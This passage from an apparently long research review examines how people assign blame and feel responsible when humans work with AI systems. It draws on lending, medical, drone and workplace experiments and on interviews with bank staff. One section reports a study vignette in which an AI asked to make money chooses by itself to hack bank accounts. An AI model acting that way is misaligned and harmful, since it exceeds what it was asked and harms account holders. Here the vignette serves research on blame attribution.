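The evidence against the self-worth explanation is fairly good. The evidence that autonomy matters and mind does not is weaker, because the measures were so different. Participants divided autonomy between the teammates on the same kind of slider they had just used for responsibility, but they rated mind on an ordinary scale, and only for the teammate. Similar questions tend to produce similar answers, so the autonomy answers were more likely to match the responsibility answers. Participants also judged responsibility first, so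 some may have decided that the human was responsible and then concluded that the human must have had more freedom. To rule this out, researchers would have to vary the AI's autonomy themselves, as a later experiment did.

### What the slider leaves out

The participants came from an online panel. None of them had actually read a payslip or had a job to lose, and an experienced analyst might judge differently. Nyilasy and colleagues measured only stated opinions, so the results do not show whether people who accept responsibility on a slider would also report an error or accept a warning on their record. The studies were also not preregistered, meaning that the researchers had not publicly committed to hypotheses and analyses beforehand, which leaves more room to choose analyses that happen to produce an effect. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain six differences in the same direction,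 most of them medium-sized.

More seriously, the slider doesn't let participants blame the bank or the vendor. A participant who would rather do so, but sees the AI as a mere tool, has only the employee left to blame. A high score for the employee may therefore mean only that participants think some person should answer for the mistake, not necessarily the employee.

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes an experiment in which participants read about a hospital AI triage system that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died. They rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it. Participants rated the nurse about equally responsible whether the system needed the nurse's approval or the nurse stepped in only when necessary. This rating changed greatly only when the system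 ran without human oversight.

The researchers also varied how well the system was designed, including whether anybody understood its capabilities and limits. When the design was poor, people blamed the IT staff and the board more, but they did not blame the nurse any less. If people judge banks in the same way, an inquiry that exposes failings by the vendor and the model team may not much reduce the blame placed on the analyst.

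The lending scenarios also did not specify who had the final say. The analyst in the refused-loan case could override the score and signed the form. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect will depend on such details, and might reverse if the AI had broad authority and the human had to follow a fixed procedure. Their explanation implies that people would hold the analyst more responsible than the employees in their scenarios, though they did not test this.

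### When the backup also fails

Earlier research on automated cars found a similar pattern. Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) described crashes in which a pedestrian died and two drivers shared control of the car. The main driver steered, and a backup driver was supposed to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal role on separate 100-point scales, so blaming one driver did not automatically lower the other's rating.

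In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the backup swerved into the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the backup, and it made little difference whether the backup was a human or a machine. In other stories, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. In these stories, participants in the first two experiments blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. They gave a machine a blame rating of 68 when the other driver was also a machine, but between 53 and 57 when the other driver was human, although the machine had done the same thing in both cases.

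The slider therefore cannot fully explain the lending results. However, the gap shrank to about 11 points when participants read realistic news stories, and to less than 3 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

The refused loan resembles the second kind of crash. The model misread the customer's income, and the analyst, whose job was to catch such errors, missed the mistake. An observer may also overestimate what she could have done. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* reports that observers blame people more if they could in theory have taken control, even when they had no time or ability to do so. If this holds for lending, observers would blame the analyst more because she had the power to override the score, even if forty files a day left her no time to read page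 nine.

### Agreeing with the AI or overriding it

In the car experiments, both drivers made the same mistake. A reviewer can also disagree with the AI, and medical experiments suggest that this is risky for the reviewer. In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, participants acted as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025), 72.9 per cent sided with the patient if an AI system had found the bleed, compared with 50.0 per cent if the AI had also missed it. For lung cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 65.2 per cent.

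The radiologist did not clearly benefit when the AI made the same mistake. When no AI was involved, 56.3 per cent of participants sided with the patient in the bleed case and 63.5 per cent in the cancer case, and neither figure differed significantly from the result when the AI had also missed the problem. The radiologist did look worse when the AI had caught the problem.

Some jurors learned how often the AI was wrong when it reported nothing abnormal. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share siding with the patient from half to about a third. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein, one of the researchers, said the error rates made jurors "more radiologist friendly". A bank could similarly tell its complaints unit how often the scoring model is wrong about applicants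 with unusual incomes.

The hospital's procedures may also affect whom people blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment with 282 participants. How liable the participants considered the radiologist depended partly on how the AI fitted into the radiologist's work, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

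These radiologists had overlooked something that the AI found, but other doctors consider an AI's advice and reject it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how 2,000 American adults judge doctors who accept or reject such advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American and 1,358 German laypeople, and added 248 German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. In the scenario, an AI system recommends either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

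American laypeople rated doctors who gave the standard dose at 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if they gave it against the AI's advice. For doctors who gave the non-standard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. Agreeing with the AI thus raised the rating by about 0.4 points for either dose. For the non-standard dose, agreement made a larger difference among German doctors (about 6.1 against 5.3) and hardly any among German laypeople (4.80 against 4.73). All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's standard advice and gave a non-standard dose.

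Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law may encourage doctors to follow AI advice. But every condition in their experiment included an AI, so the 0.4-point difference could be a reward for agreeing with it or a penalty for disagreeing, though the radiology results suggest a penalty.

In lending, an analyst would risk the most blame by approving an application with a low score. If the customer then defaulted, the analyst would have gone against both the model and normal practice, whereas she could defend a wrong refusal by pointing to the score. An analyst who expects to be judged this way has a reason to refuse even when the file supports the customer. It is uncertain whether bank managers judge this way, because these participants were thinking about patients and doctors.

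### When people blame the AI more

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) includes a scenario in which a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated blame on separate scales, giving the AI 78.4 out of 100 and the user 45.

A second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user ordered it to hack the accounts, the user received a blame score of 86.7 and the AI 47.4. When the user only asked for money and the AI chose the method, the AI received 73.7 and the user 49.7. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. Because Carro and Lagnado varied the AI's autonomy directly, their experiment is stronger evidence that autonomy affects blame than the mediation analysis in the lending study. The results also suggest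 that blame depends mainly on who chose the harmful method.

The researchers then reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants consistently saw the human as the greater cause of the harm, even when the human and the AI performed the same action. They also blamed the AI when it decided to hack a bank, but they seem to have expected more of a person.

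In a further version that included the AI's developer, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. This reduced the causal role they gave the user but not the one they gave the AI. Participants in the triage study did not judge the nurse any less harshly when the design was poor. The two studies are not strictly comparable, but one plausible reason for the difference is that the nurse was handling the patient's case, much as a loan analyst handles an application, whereas the user had only set a harmless goal.

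*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* also found that people assign responsibility according to the division of work. In this experiment, participants read about a legal decision in which the AI's involvement was low, moderate or high. As involvement rose from low to high, the human's perceived responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The AI's rating rose by more than the human's fell, which a slider that divides a fixed total between them could not have shown.

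All these participants judged imaginary cases. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, gave 342 Chinese students real reasoning problems and let two-thirds of them consult ChatGPT. After learning whether each answer was right, students rated how much their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task had contributed to the result. Those who used ChatGPT freely tended to credit themselves for correct answers and blame the AI or the task for wrong ones.

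Students in another group had to respond to three questions before finalising each answer, including their own reason for it and what would make them reject ChatGPT's recommendation. This halved Ren's measure of self-serving bias, from 0.42 to 0.21. These students also attributed their wrong answers less to the AI's advice, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

Ren's students made the mistakes themselves, so the experiment is better evidence of how people explain their own errors than a study that asks them to imagine an audit. But nobody could discipline the students for a wrong answer. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, and the students might have blamed a fellow student just as readily. The results therefore support the prediction that people blame AI to protect themselves, but don't show that they blame it more than they would blame a person.

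Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026) found in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?* that people who rated their own AI expertise more highly blamed the AI more after a failure. If the same is true in banks, a model team might blame the model for an error that a branch manager would blame on the analyst.

### Why the results differ

People can blame an AI more than the human working with it, yet still blame that human more than they would if the teammate were another human. This explains some of the disagreement between studies. In the first lending experiment, participants gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility but still took more themselves than participants with a human colleague did. Carro and Lagnado's 78.4 points for the AI therefore do not contradict AI-induced human responsibility, because they compare the AI with the human in the same case.

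Blame depends at least as much on what participants know about the mistake. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 participants, covering driving, medical and military decisions in which the human and the machine each acted independently. In the first two, participants put more blame on whichever had broken a norm, and by the same margin whether it was the human or the machine. Awad and colleagues found much the same when only one driver had made an error. People blame the human more than the machine mainly when both have erred, or when nobody knows which one did.

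The findings on self-interest are harder to reconcile. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* reports three preregistered studies with 1,259 participants, in which people blamed the AI for their own transgressions but not for others'. In the lending experiments, an AI teammate increased perceived responsibility equally for oneself and for Jo. The most likely reason is that the lending participants had nothing to excuse, because they knew only that their team had made a mistake. An analyst who has just discovered the letter on page nine may be more like Ren's students. Few experiments have people make a decision and then account for it, though the drone simulation by Faas and colleagues comes closer.

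For the refused loan, whom people blame could depend on the bank's records. If the complaints unit sees only a low score and a signed refusal, it knows both the model and the analyst were wrong, and the experiments suggest it will judge the analyst more harshly. If the file also records that the model treated parental benefit as permanent income and that its listed reasons did not indicate this, the unit can see where the error began. That should shift some of the blame to the model and perhaps to the people who approved it, although the triage study suggests the unit might still blame the analyst just as much.

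## What makes a reviewer feel more or less responsible?

The analyst has little control over how much other people blame her for the refused loan, but how responsible she feels depends partly on how the bank organises the review. Two experiments changed one part of a review and kept the task the same. People who oversaw a simulated drone felt less responsible for a crash when an AI system left them only one action to choose. Managers who checked documents took less responsibility when they read that an "AI employee" had drafted them, but only if their own firms listed AI agents on organisation charts.

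### Six actions or one

An AI system that blocks dangerous choices can make an overseer's work safer, but it also leaves the overseer responsible for less. Faas and colleagues studied how people in that position judge their own responsibility. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274.

Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In each video the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, and a sound signaled the participant to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

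A simulated AI system had already assessed the actions. Depending on the participant's group, it left all six available or greyed out the less safe ones, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, because the researchers wanted each participant to experience at least one failure. Participants answered the questionnaire about responsibility straight afterwards.

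Participants with one available action agreed less with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" than participants with two, four or six. The other three groups did not differ significantly, so having two available actions seems to preserve a sense of responsibility about as well as having six.

The participants with one available action also decided fastest and most accurately. Their accuracy is unsurprising, because for nine rounds that action was the right one and they only had to click it in time. More surprisingly, people with two options did no better than people with six. The restrictions improved decisions only when they left the overseer no choice of action. Faas and colleagues ask whether to require human oversight in such cases, since the human adds little and does not feel responsible.

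### Feeling that one caused the crash

Three other statements in the questionnaire, such as "I could have prevented the drone from crashing", concerned causation. Two concerned knowledge: whether participants could have foreseen the crash and whether they understood why it happened. Participants with one action scored lower on both.

A standard conversion of the published test statistics suggests that the number of options explains about 36 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of their own responsibility, 21 per cent in their ratings of causation and 6 per cent in their ratings of knowledge.

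People with one option understandably felt that they had caused less. Their lower knowledge scores are harder to explain, because every group saw the same videos and instrument readings. Perhaps people with one option had no need to work out what was going wrong, which would also fit their faster decisions.

Faas and colleagues found that participants' ratings of responsibility, causation and knowledge fell together, but they did not test whether weaker feelings of causation or knowledge led participants to feel less responsible. The ratings likely overlap somewhat, since someone who denies being responsible for a crash will probably also deny having caused it.

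The paper is inconsistent about whether the responsibility these participants gave up shifted to the AI system. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI and its developer did not differ between groups. The results section compares participants who had one action with those who had six, and reports a significant difference in ratings of the AI but no significant difference for the developer. It says the AI's ratings "varied more" with one action, which doesn't make clear whether they were higher or lower. By the same conversion, this effect explains only about 3 per cent of the variation, so at most a little of the responsibility moved to the AI. Most of it seems to have gone to no one, which was possible because participants rated each party separately.

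If bank staff react the same way, an analyst whose screen offers only a "confirm refusal" button would feel less responsible for the refusal but would not consider the vendor any more responsible.

### Choices that make no difference

These results are fairly encouraging for designers, who could remove bad options without making the overseer feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful decision remains. But Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices. For example, a bank could let the analyst either confirm a refusal or send the file to a queue that nobody has time to clear, which leaves her only one option in practice. Faas and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight is ineffective and should not satisfy the EU AI Act. They say much the same of an AI that leaves the overseer one suitable action and one unsuitable one.

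The researchers believe that participants could tell the difference. Everyone could reject all the actions, but doing so could not rescue the drone, and few people did it. (The counts for the four groups total 50 of about 2,800 decisions, although the paper's discussion gives 44.) Participants with one action could also reject it, and they still felt less responsible.

In the tenth round, no action could have prevented the crash, so participants with six options had no more control over it than participants with one. They still felt more responsible, probably because some of the actions looked plausible and their choices had mattered in the previous nine rounds. People may recognise that a choice is empty when this is obvious, but not when the choice looks real. An analyst could feel fully responsible for a decision on an amber file even if a lending limit later in the process would have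 blocked the loan whatever she decided.

The participants had little experience flying drones, and nothing real depended on their choices. After each decision, they had to explain in writing why they had chosen that action over another. Few employees have to do this for every case, so writing these explanations may have made participants in all four groups feel more responsible than they would at work.

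### An AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human

Some firms now give AI agents a name, a job description and a manager, though the underlying technology is often the same as in agents that employees use as tools. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, describe an imaginary finance agent called Heath Ledger, which matches invoices to purchase orders and drafts approval memos but cannot release a payment until a manager signs. Their real examples include the bank BNY Mellon, which reports having "digital employees" on its payments team, and Amazon Connect, a product for contact centres, which promotes "intelligent teammates".

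Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Thirty-one per cent said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what. The practice was more common in large firms.

About a week later, in January 2026, 857 of these managers returned for an experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The human resources managers received job descriptions and the finance managers received budgets. A third of the managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another third read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them. The rest read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee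 who reported to them. The documents were the same in all three groups.

Afterwards, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders and the AI system. They could also request a further review. Nearly everyone did when it was free, so the researchers changed the incentives. Managers who requested a review now gained money if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost money if they had caught more.

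### A small effect overall and a larger one in some firms

Across all 813 managers, describing the author as an AI employee instead of an AI tool had no significant average effect on any of the main outcomes. It did have effects among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Outcome | Change, all managers | Change, no AI agents on chart | Change, AI agents on chart | Level with "AI tool", AI agents on chart |
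|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | −0.4 | +1.5 | −7.1 | 37 |
| Requests for further review | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 | 50 |
| Accountability given to oneself | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 | 51 |
| Accountability given to the AI | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 | 19 |
| Accountability given to the team | −2.5 | −4.1 | +2.8 | 21 |

In firms that list AI agents on their organizational charts, managers who reviewed ALEX-3's work assigned themselves about 42 of 100 responsibility points, compared with 51 for managers who had supposedly used a tool. They assigned most of the difference to the AI system.

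The human employee did not have this effect. Managers in these firms caught slightly more errors, requested fewer further reviews and took slightly more accountability themselves when the author was a human employee rather than an AI tool, though these estimates are imprecise. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee neither as a tool nor as a human subordinate.

Their explanation is that people check a tool's output as part of their own work, whereas an employee's mistakes seem to be the employee's own. Interviewed for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (2026), Wiles compared this to calling a spreadsheet Steve, whereupon its user might eventually believe that Steve had made the mistake. A manager quoted by Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* described how colleagues discuss errors by an agent called Kevin: "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

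Unlike an employee, an AI system cannot lose a bonus or a job over a mistake. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for what happens when managers assign responsibility to something that nobody can hold to account. One manager they interviewed admitted that the company would not give the AI a poor performance review, but still thought a mistake would be "on the technology".

### How reliable the result is

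The accountability finding is weaker than the one about further review. The key test is whether describing the AI as an employee had a different effect in firms with AI agents on their organisation charts than in other firms. The difference is significant at the 1 per cent level for requests for further review and at the 5 per cent level for errors caught. For the shares of accountability people assigned to themselves and to the AI, it is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than most psychologists accept.

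The group is also small. If 23 per cent of the 813 managers worked in such firms, it included about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each description of the author. Wiles and colleagues compared many outcomes, so some differences in a group of that size are likely to arise by chance.

The trial's public registration does not settle whether the researchers had planned this comparison. The registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection, escalation, confidence, preferences about governance and attitudes to AI as the main outcomes, and mentions neither accountability nor organisation charts. However, the full analysis plan is not public, and the paper describes responsibility as one of the preregistered outcomes. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026), a newsletter post about the paper, notes that the comparison did not use the main preregistered way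 of dividing the managers.

Wiles and colleagues also could not decide at random which firms put AI agents on their charts. Firms that do this are larger and more enthusiastic about AI, and another difference might explain the result. The researchers checked managers' use of AI, industry and company size, and none of these produced the same pattern.

The three descriptions also differed in more than the author's title. In the tool version, managers had "recently started using" the AI and had produced the drafts with it. ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and had drafted the documents alone. Managers may have checked ALEX-3's work less because it had apparently been doing the job for six months. They may also have felt less accountable because they had not written the drafts. However, the human employee had also worked there for six months and did not have the same effect.

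The experiment provides moderate evidence that giving AI a formal place in an organisation can weaken a reviewer's sense of responsibility, but little evidence that just giving it a name does so.

### How summaries changed the finding

Managers whose firms list AI agents on their organisation charts identified 18 per cent fewer errors when AI "was framed as an employee". They also attributed less accountability for errors to individuals, by 9 percentage points, and more to the AI, by 8. These figures come from BCG's online summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, an article about the experiment by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, published in *Harvard Business Review* in May 2026. The summary by BCG, a consulting firm that employs several of the researchers, does not mention that the figures apply only to this group of managers, which makes the result seem more general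 than it is.

*AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026) also reports the 18 per cent without the restriction. *Adding AI ‘employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), published in Fortune, omits both the restriction and the figure. Rogelberg adds that participants who reviewed the AI employee's work worried more about losing their jobs and had less trust in how their employers would use AI. The March draft of the paper reports no such effect on job security. It does report, but only as a correlation in the survey, that managers whose leaders present AI as an employee tend to be more worried and less trusting.

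The reported drop in errors caught also varies between versions. The March draft gives 16 per cent, based on an accuracy score that also counts false alarms. Heil reports that a newer version, subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Accountability*, gives 17 per cent and leaves the other main figures unchanged. All of these correspond to a drop of about seven percentage points, so the difference is unimportant. The restriction missing from the summaries matters much more, because a bank that has never put an AI agent on a chart could read them and expect a problem that the experiment did not find in firms like it.

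### Passing the file to somebody else

Wiles told HCAMag that managers who asked for another review were "kicking it down the road". Heil reports that the newer version of the paper calls this a "hot potato" effect. Asking for another review creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone, which may reduce the blame if an error is found later.

The March draft also contains a more charitable explanation. Managers in all groups missed more than half of the errors on average, so under the payment rule most of them had good reason to ask for help. In firms with AI agents on their charts, managers who reviewed ALEX-3's work were about 17 percentage points more likely to decide correctly whether to ask for help than those who had supposedly used a tool. Though they had checked less well, they were more likely to ask for the help they needed. However, they did not report significantly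 less confidence in signing off, so it is unclear whether they knew how much they had missed.

The second reviewer, whom the experiment did not include, determines whether passing on the file does any harm. The customer may be better off if the loan analyst sends an amber file to a colleague who reads all of it. But if the colleague assumes the analyst has already read page nine, both will have signed the refusal without feeling fully responsible for it.

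### Who owns a draft that an AI wrote?

The experiment also suggests how far managers accept AI-generated text as their own work. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool themselves, much like an employee who asks a chatbot for a first draft. On average, they gave themselves 59 of the 100 points of accountability, their team 21 and the AI system 14. Most evidently accepted the main responsibility for the text, but few can have accepted all of it.

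Managers in firms without AI agents on their organization charts gave themselves 62 points for work done with a tool, while managers in firms with them gave themselves 51. This gap is at least as large as the effect of describing the AI as an employee. Working beside AI agents may gradually make people feel less accountable for any AI-assisted work, but the two groups of managers also differed in other ways.

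Wiles suggested to HCAMag that people check a chatbot's draft of an email because "it has my name at the bottom". But a signature alone may not be enough to make a reviewer feel responsible. Although the loan analyst's name is on the refusal, she did not choose the scoring system, ask it for a score or write the reasons it listed. In those respects she is closer to the managers who received ALEX-3's drafts than to someone who asks a chatbot for help. A support agent who asks an AI system for a reply and then edits it has more reason to regard the answer as her own.

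### What choice and labels have in common

In both experiments, people's sense of responsibility changed even though their control did not. Nobody could have prevented the final drone crash, and every manager had the same documents and the same power to correct them. How responsible an employee feels is therefore a poor guide to how much responsibility she has. Analysts at a bank may say in a survey that they feel accountable even if they cannot change the outcome.

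Feeling less responsible did not always go with worse work either. The drone overseers who felt least responsible made the best decisions, while the managers who gave up some of their accountability caught fewer errors. This is probably because the drone's AI was right for nine rounds, whereas the documents contained deliberate errors. An overseer can stop thinking without making worse decisions as long as the system is right. But a lending model is right about most customers and wrong about some, so an analyst who relaxes may do well for months and then miss the letter from the employer.

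Neither experiment shows that feeling less responsible makes people check less carefully, because both measured responsibility after the work was done. Managers who knew they had skimmed the documents may have assigned accountability to the AI to excuse themselves.

Nyilasy and colleagues found in their lending experiments that people held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI, and the results for labels also help explain when this happens. Managers in firms without AI agents on their organisation charts similarly gave themselves about seven points more responsibility when the author was an AI employee than when it was a human one. Managers in firms with AI agents on their charts gave themselves more when the author was human. Nyilasy and colleagues had suggested that their effect might reverse if people saw the AI as having broad authority, and a place on the organisation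 chart may give that impression. These comparisons are between small groups, so this explanation is tentative.

### Workload, expertise and explanations

There is much less evidence on how workload affects a reviewer's sense of responsibility. Both experiments put people under time pressure, but neither varied it. An analyst with forty files a day might feel less responsible for each one because she knows she cannot read it properly. Or she might feel more responsible because she chose which pages to skip. Researchers could test this by giving some reviewers ten files and others forty, then asking both groups how responsible they feel for the same error.

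It is also unclear whether expertise makes reviewers feel more or less responsible. The drone overseers were novices, and Faas and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected how responsible they felt. Most of the managers were experienced reviewers, but the study did not compare them with beginners. How much the managers used AI did not explain the effect of describing the AI as an employee, so familiarity with AI may offer little protection against it. Gonzalez and colleagues found that self-rated AI experts blame the AI more after a failure, but these experts could do so without blaming themselves any less.

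In theory, explanations should help, because a reviewer who understands why a system reached its result comes closer to meeting the knowledge condition. Faas and colleagues recommend helping overseers understand the situation and the AI's limitations, but they did not test explanations. Their participants saw that the AI had greyed out an action but did not learn the specific reasons. Participants with only one option had lower knowledge scores, which suggests that information may do little for people who have no use for it.

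Requiring reviewers to give their own reasons looks more promising. Ren's students had to do this before accepting or rejecting ChatGPT's advice, and they blamed the advice less for their wrong answers. A bank could ask the analyst to write down what in the file supports a refusal before it shows her the model's listed reasons. She would then have to open the file, and the refusal would rest at least partly on her own judgement. But an analyst with a target of forty files a day does not have time to do this.

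## How do bank, compliance and customer support staff see their own responsibility?

Many bank employees cannot reject what an AI system gives them, unlike the managers and drone overseers in these experiments. In interviews, loan staff describe turning customers away because of a system they could neither overrule nor explain, and some hid its part in the decision. Anti-money-laundering analysts do make decisions, but they have more to fear from missing a criminal than from troubling an innocent customer. Call-centre agents complain mostly about AI systems that monitor and score them. The evidence is fairly good for lending, indirect for compliance and patchy for customer support.

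### Three roles for an AI system

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States about AI systems they used in their daily work. Six were doctors, five worked in banks, and the other five had jobs, ranging from crew shifts at a chain to recruitment, in which an AI system assigned or steered the work. Each interview took place at work, lasted about an hour and a half and included a demonstration of the system. A 2024 paper drew on the same interviews, so the systems are at least two years old.

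For each system, the researchers identified who made the decision that mattered, who could challenge it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences if it failed. They found that AI played one of three roles. An AI assistant supports a worker who still makes the final decision, such as a radiologist reviewing what the software has flagged. An AI arbiter makes the decision itself and leaves a worker to explain it. An AI manager sets the default that everybody follows, such as a shift schedule or a recommended job candidate. A recruiting director said of his system's recommendations that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

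Lee and colleagues classed a system as an assistant if weighing and overriding its output was a normal part of the job, and as a manager if staff had to justify departing from it. The same software can therefore be an assistant in one workplace and a manager in another. The analyst in the refused-loan case can override the score, so on paper the AI system is an assistant. If her supervisor questions her only when she overrides it, the system is closer to a manager.

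### Explaining a refusal that the system made

All five bank employees worked with automated underwriting, in which a system approves or refuses a loan and an employee tells the customer. One banker, aged 21, said that customers ask her, not the system, why they were turned down, and that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Lee and colleagues call someone in this position an "explainer-of-record".

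The bankers had little information with which to explain the system's decisions. One loan officer's system gave answers such as "no" and "refer with caution". He remembered two friends in very similar circumstances, only one of whom got a loan, and all he could offer was "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." The bankers mainly wanted to be able to tell customers what had counted against them and what they could change before applying again. Two branch managers also described customers whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers thought the system had failed to account for what mattered in these cases, but it gave them few ways to record the circumstances or change the result.

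Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers answer for outcomes the AI system decided. In the invented bank, the term fits the front-desk adviser with a red file better than the analyst, who at least signs her own refusals.

The concept is broader than Bovens's idea of accountability because it covers anyone who has to justify a decision, explain it or bear its consequences. The bankers quoted in the paper describe embarrassing conversations, not warnings or lost bonuses. Customers can demand reasons and take their business elsewhere, but they cannot discipline a banker. The interviews are therefore good evidence that loan staff feel answerable to customers for the system's refusals, but weak evidence that employers punish staff for those refusals.

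A sample of five people is also too small to show how common the feeling is. Because most people in each of the three roles came from the same line of work, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the bankers' difficulties arose from the system's authority or from lending itself, which has always involved disappointing people face to face.

### Six years at a German bank

*‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) looks more closely at what loan staff do about this. It draws on fieldwork between January 2019 and January 2025 at a German bank with about 135,000 employees. Mayer observed loan officers at work for about 31 days, and spoke to 55 of them and 15 customers.

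Before 2017 the officers made most loan decisions themselves, within industry rules that excluded, for instance, the unemployed. In borderline cases they could lend at a higher interest rate. When they refused a loan, they usually had a reason the customer could recognise, such as too much existing debt, and could present the refusal as for the customer's own good. In 2017 management gave the decision to an AI system, hoping for more consistent lending and fewer defaults. An officer now enters the customer's data and clicks a button, and the system approves or refuses the loan and sets its terms. It lists the reasons for each refusal in a page of bullet points.

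Officers often found the system's reasons baffling. One could not see why it would refuse someone with an above-average income and no debts. The only reason on the page was an "unstable financial situation".

An earlier paper helps to explain why nobody in the branch could help. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, interviewed 39 loan officers, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the system's vendor during 2019. The paper gives the bank and the system pseudonyms, but it is almost certainly the same bank, since the size and the date of the system match and Mayer worked on both studies. (Some of the same officers probably appear in both, so the two papers are best read as one body of evidence.)

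According to Strich and colleagues, only a few people at the vendor knew how the system reached its decisions. The bank's managers knew no more than its loan officers. The system learned from repayment data that people who had recently moved to Germany were more likely to default, and it began to refuse anyone who had lived there for less than six months. The vendor's management board had to approve that criterion, so the people who knowingly decided to refuse newcomers were unlikely to meet the refused customers or the loan officers who dealt with them.

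### Hiding the system

Many of the officers responded with what Mayer and colleagues call masking. They kept the computer screen turned away from the customer, kept the page of reasons to themselves and explained the decision in the terms they had always used. When the page listed low income as a reason and the officer thought the income was good, he might mention a new threshold or a problem in the customer's credit history. One officer found it convenient to attribute such thresholds to inflation or the currency market, since the customer had no way of knowing whether this was true.

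They did this mainly to protect their jobs. Customers came to the branch to see an expert, and an officer who admitted he only typed in the data might persuade them to apply online next time. One officer described this as rationalising himself out of the equation.

Masking also makes the officer appear responsible for the system's decision. The customer believes that an experienced banker considered her finances and turned her down, so the officer attracts the blame. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" usually describes people whom others put in this position, but these officers chose it to keep their standing as experts. They also became responsible for the reasons they made up to explain the system's refusals. A customer who does not know that a system decided also has no reason to use her legal right to have a person review the decision.

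### What masking did to customers' trust

The invented reasons often failed to convince customers. In one consultation that Mayer observed, an officer told a customer that his credit history was the problem. The customer replied that he had no outstanding debts. The officer insisted that there must be an entry he did not know about, and the customer gave up, saying "Mhm, okay, weird." Other customers assumed that the officer knew best, or said they might try another bank.

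Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), the researchers' account of their findings for managers, adds that several customers who asked follow-up questions noticed the officers' uncertainty. These customers doubted whether the officers understood the decision at all, and some moved to a competitor.

The confusion seems well established, because Mayer watched it happen. It is harder to show that masking drove customers away, since a person who has just failed to get a loan has good reason to try another bank, however honest the explanation was. The study covers only 15 customers and has no comparison group at the same bank whose officers showed them the system's reasons. Still, by the last field visit in 2025, a manager at the bank feared customers would conclude that the technology did everything and that they might as well use a digital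 bank with no branches.

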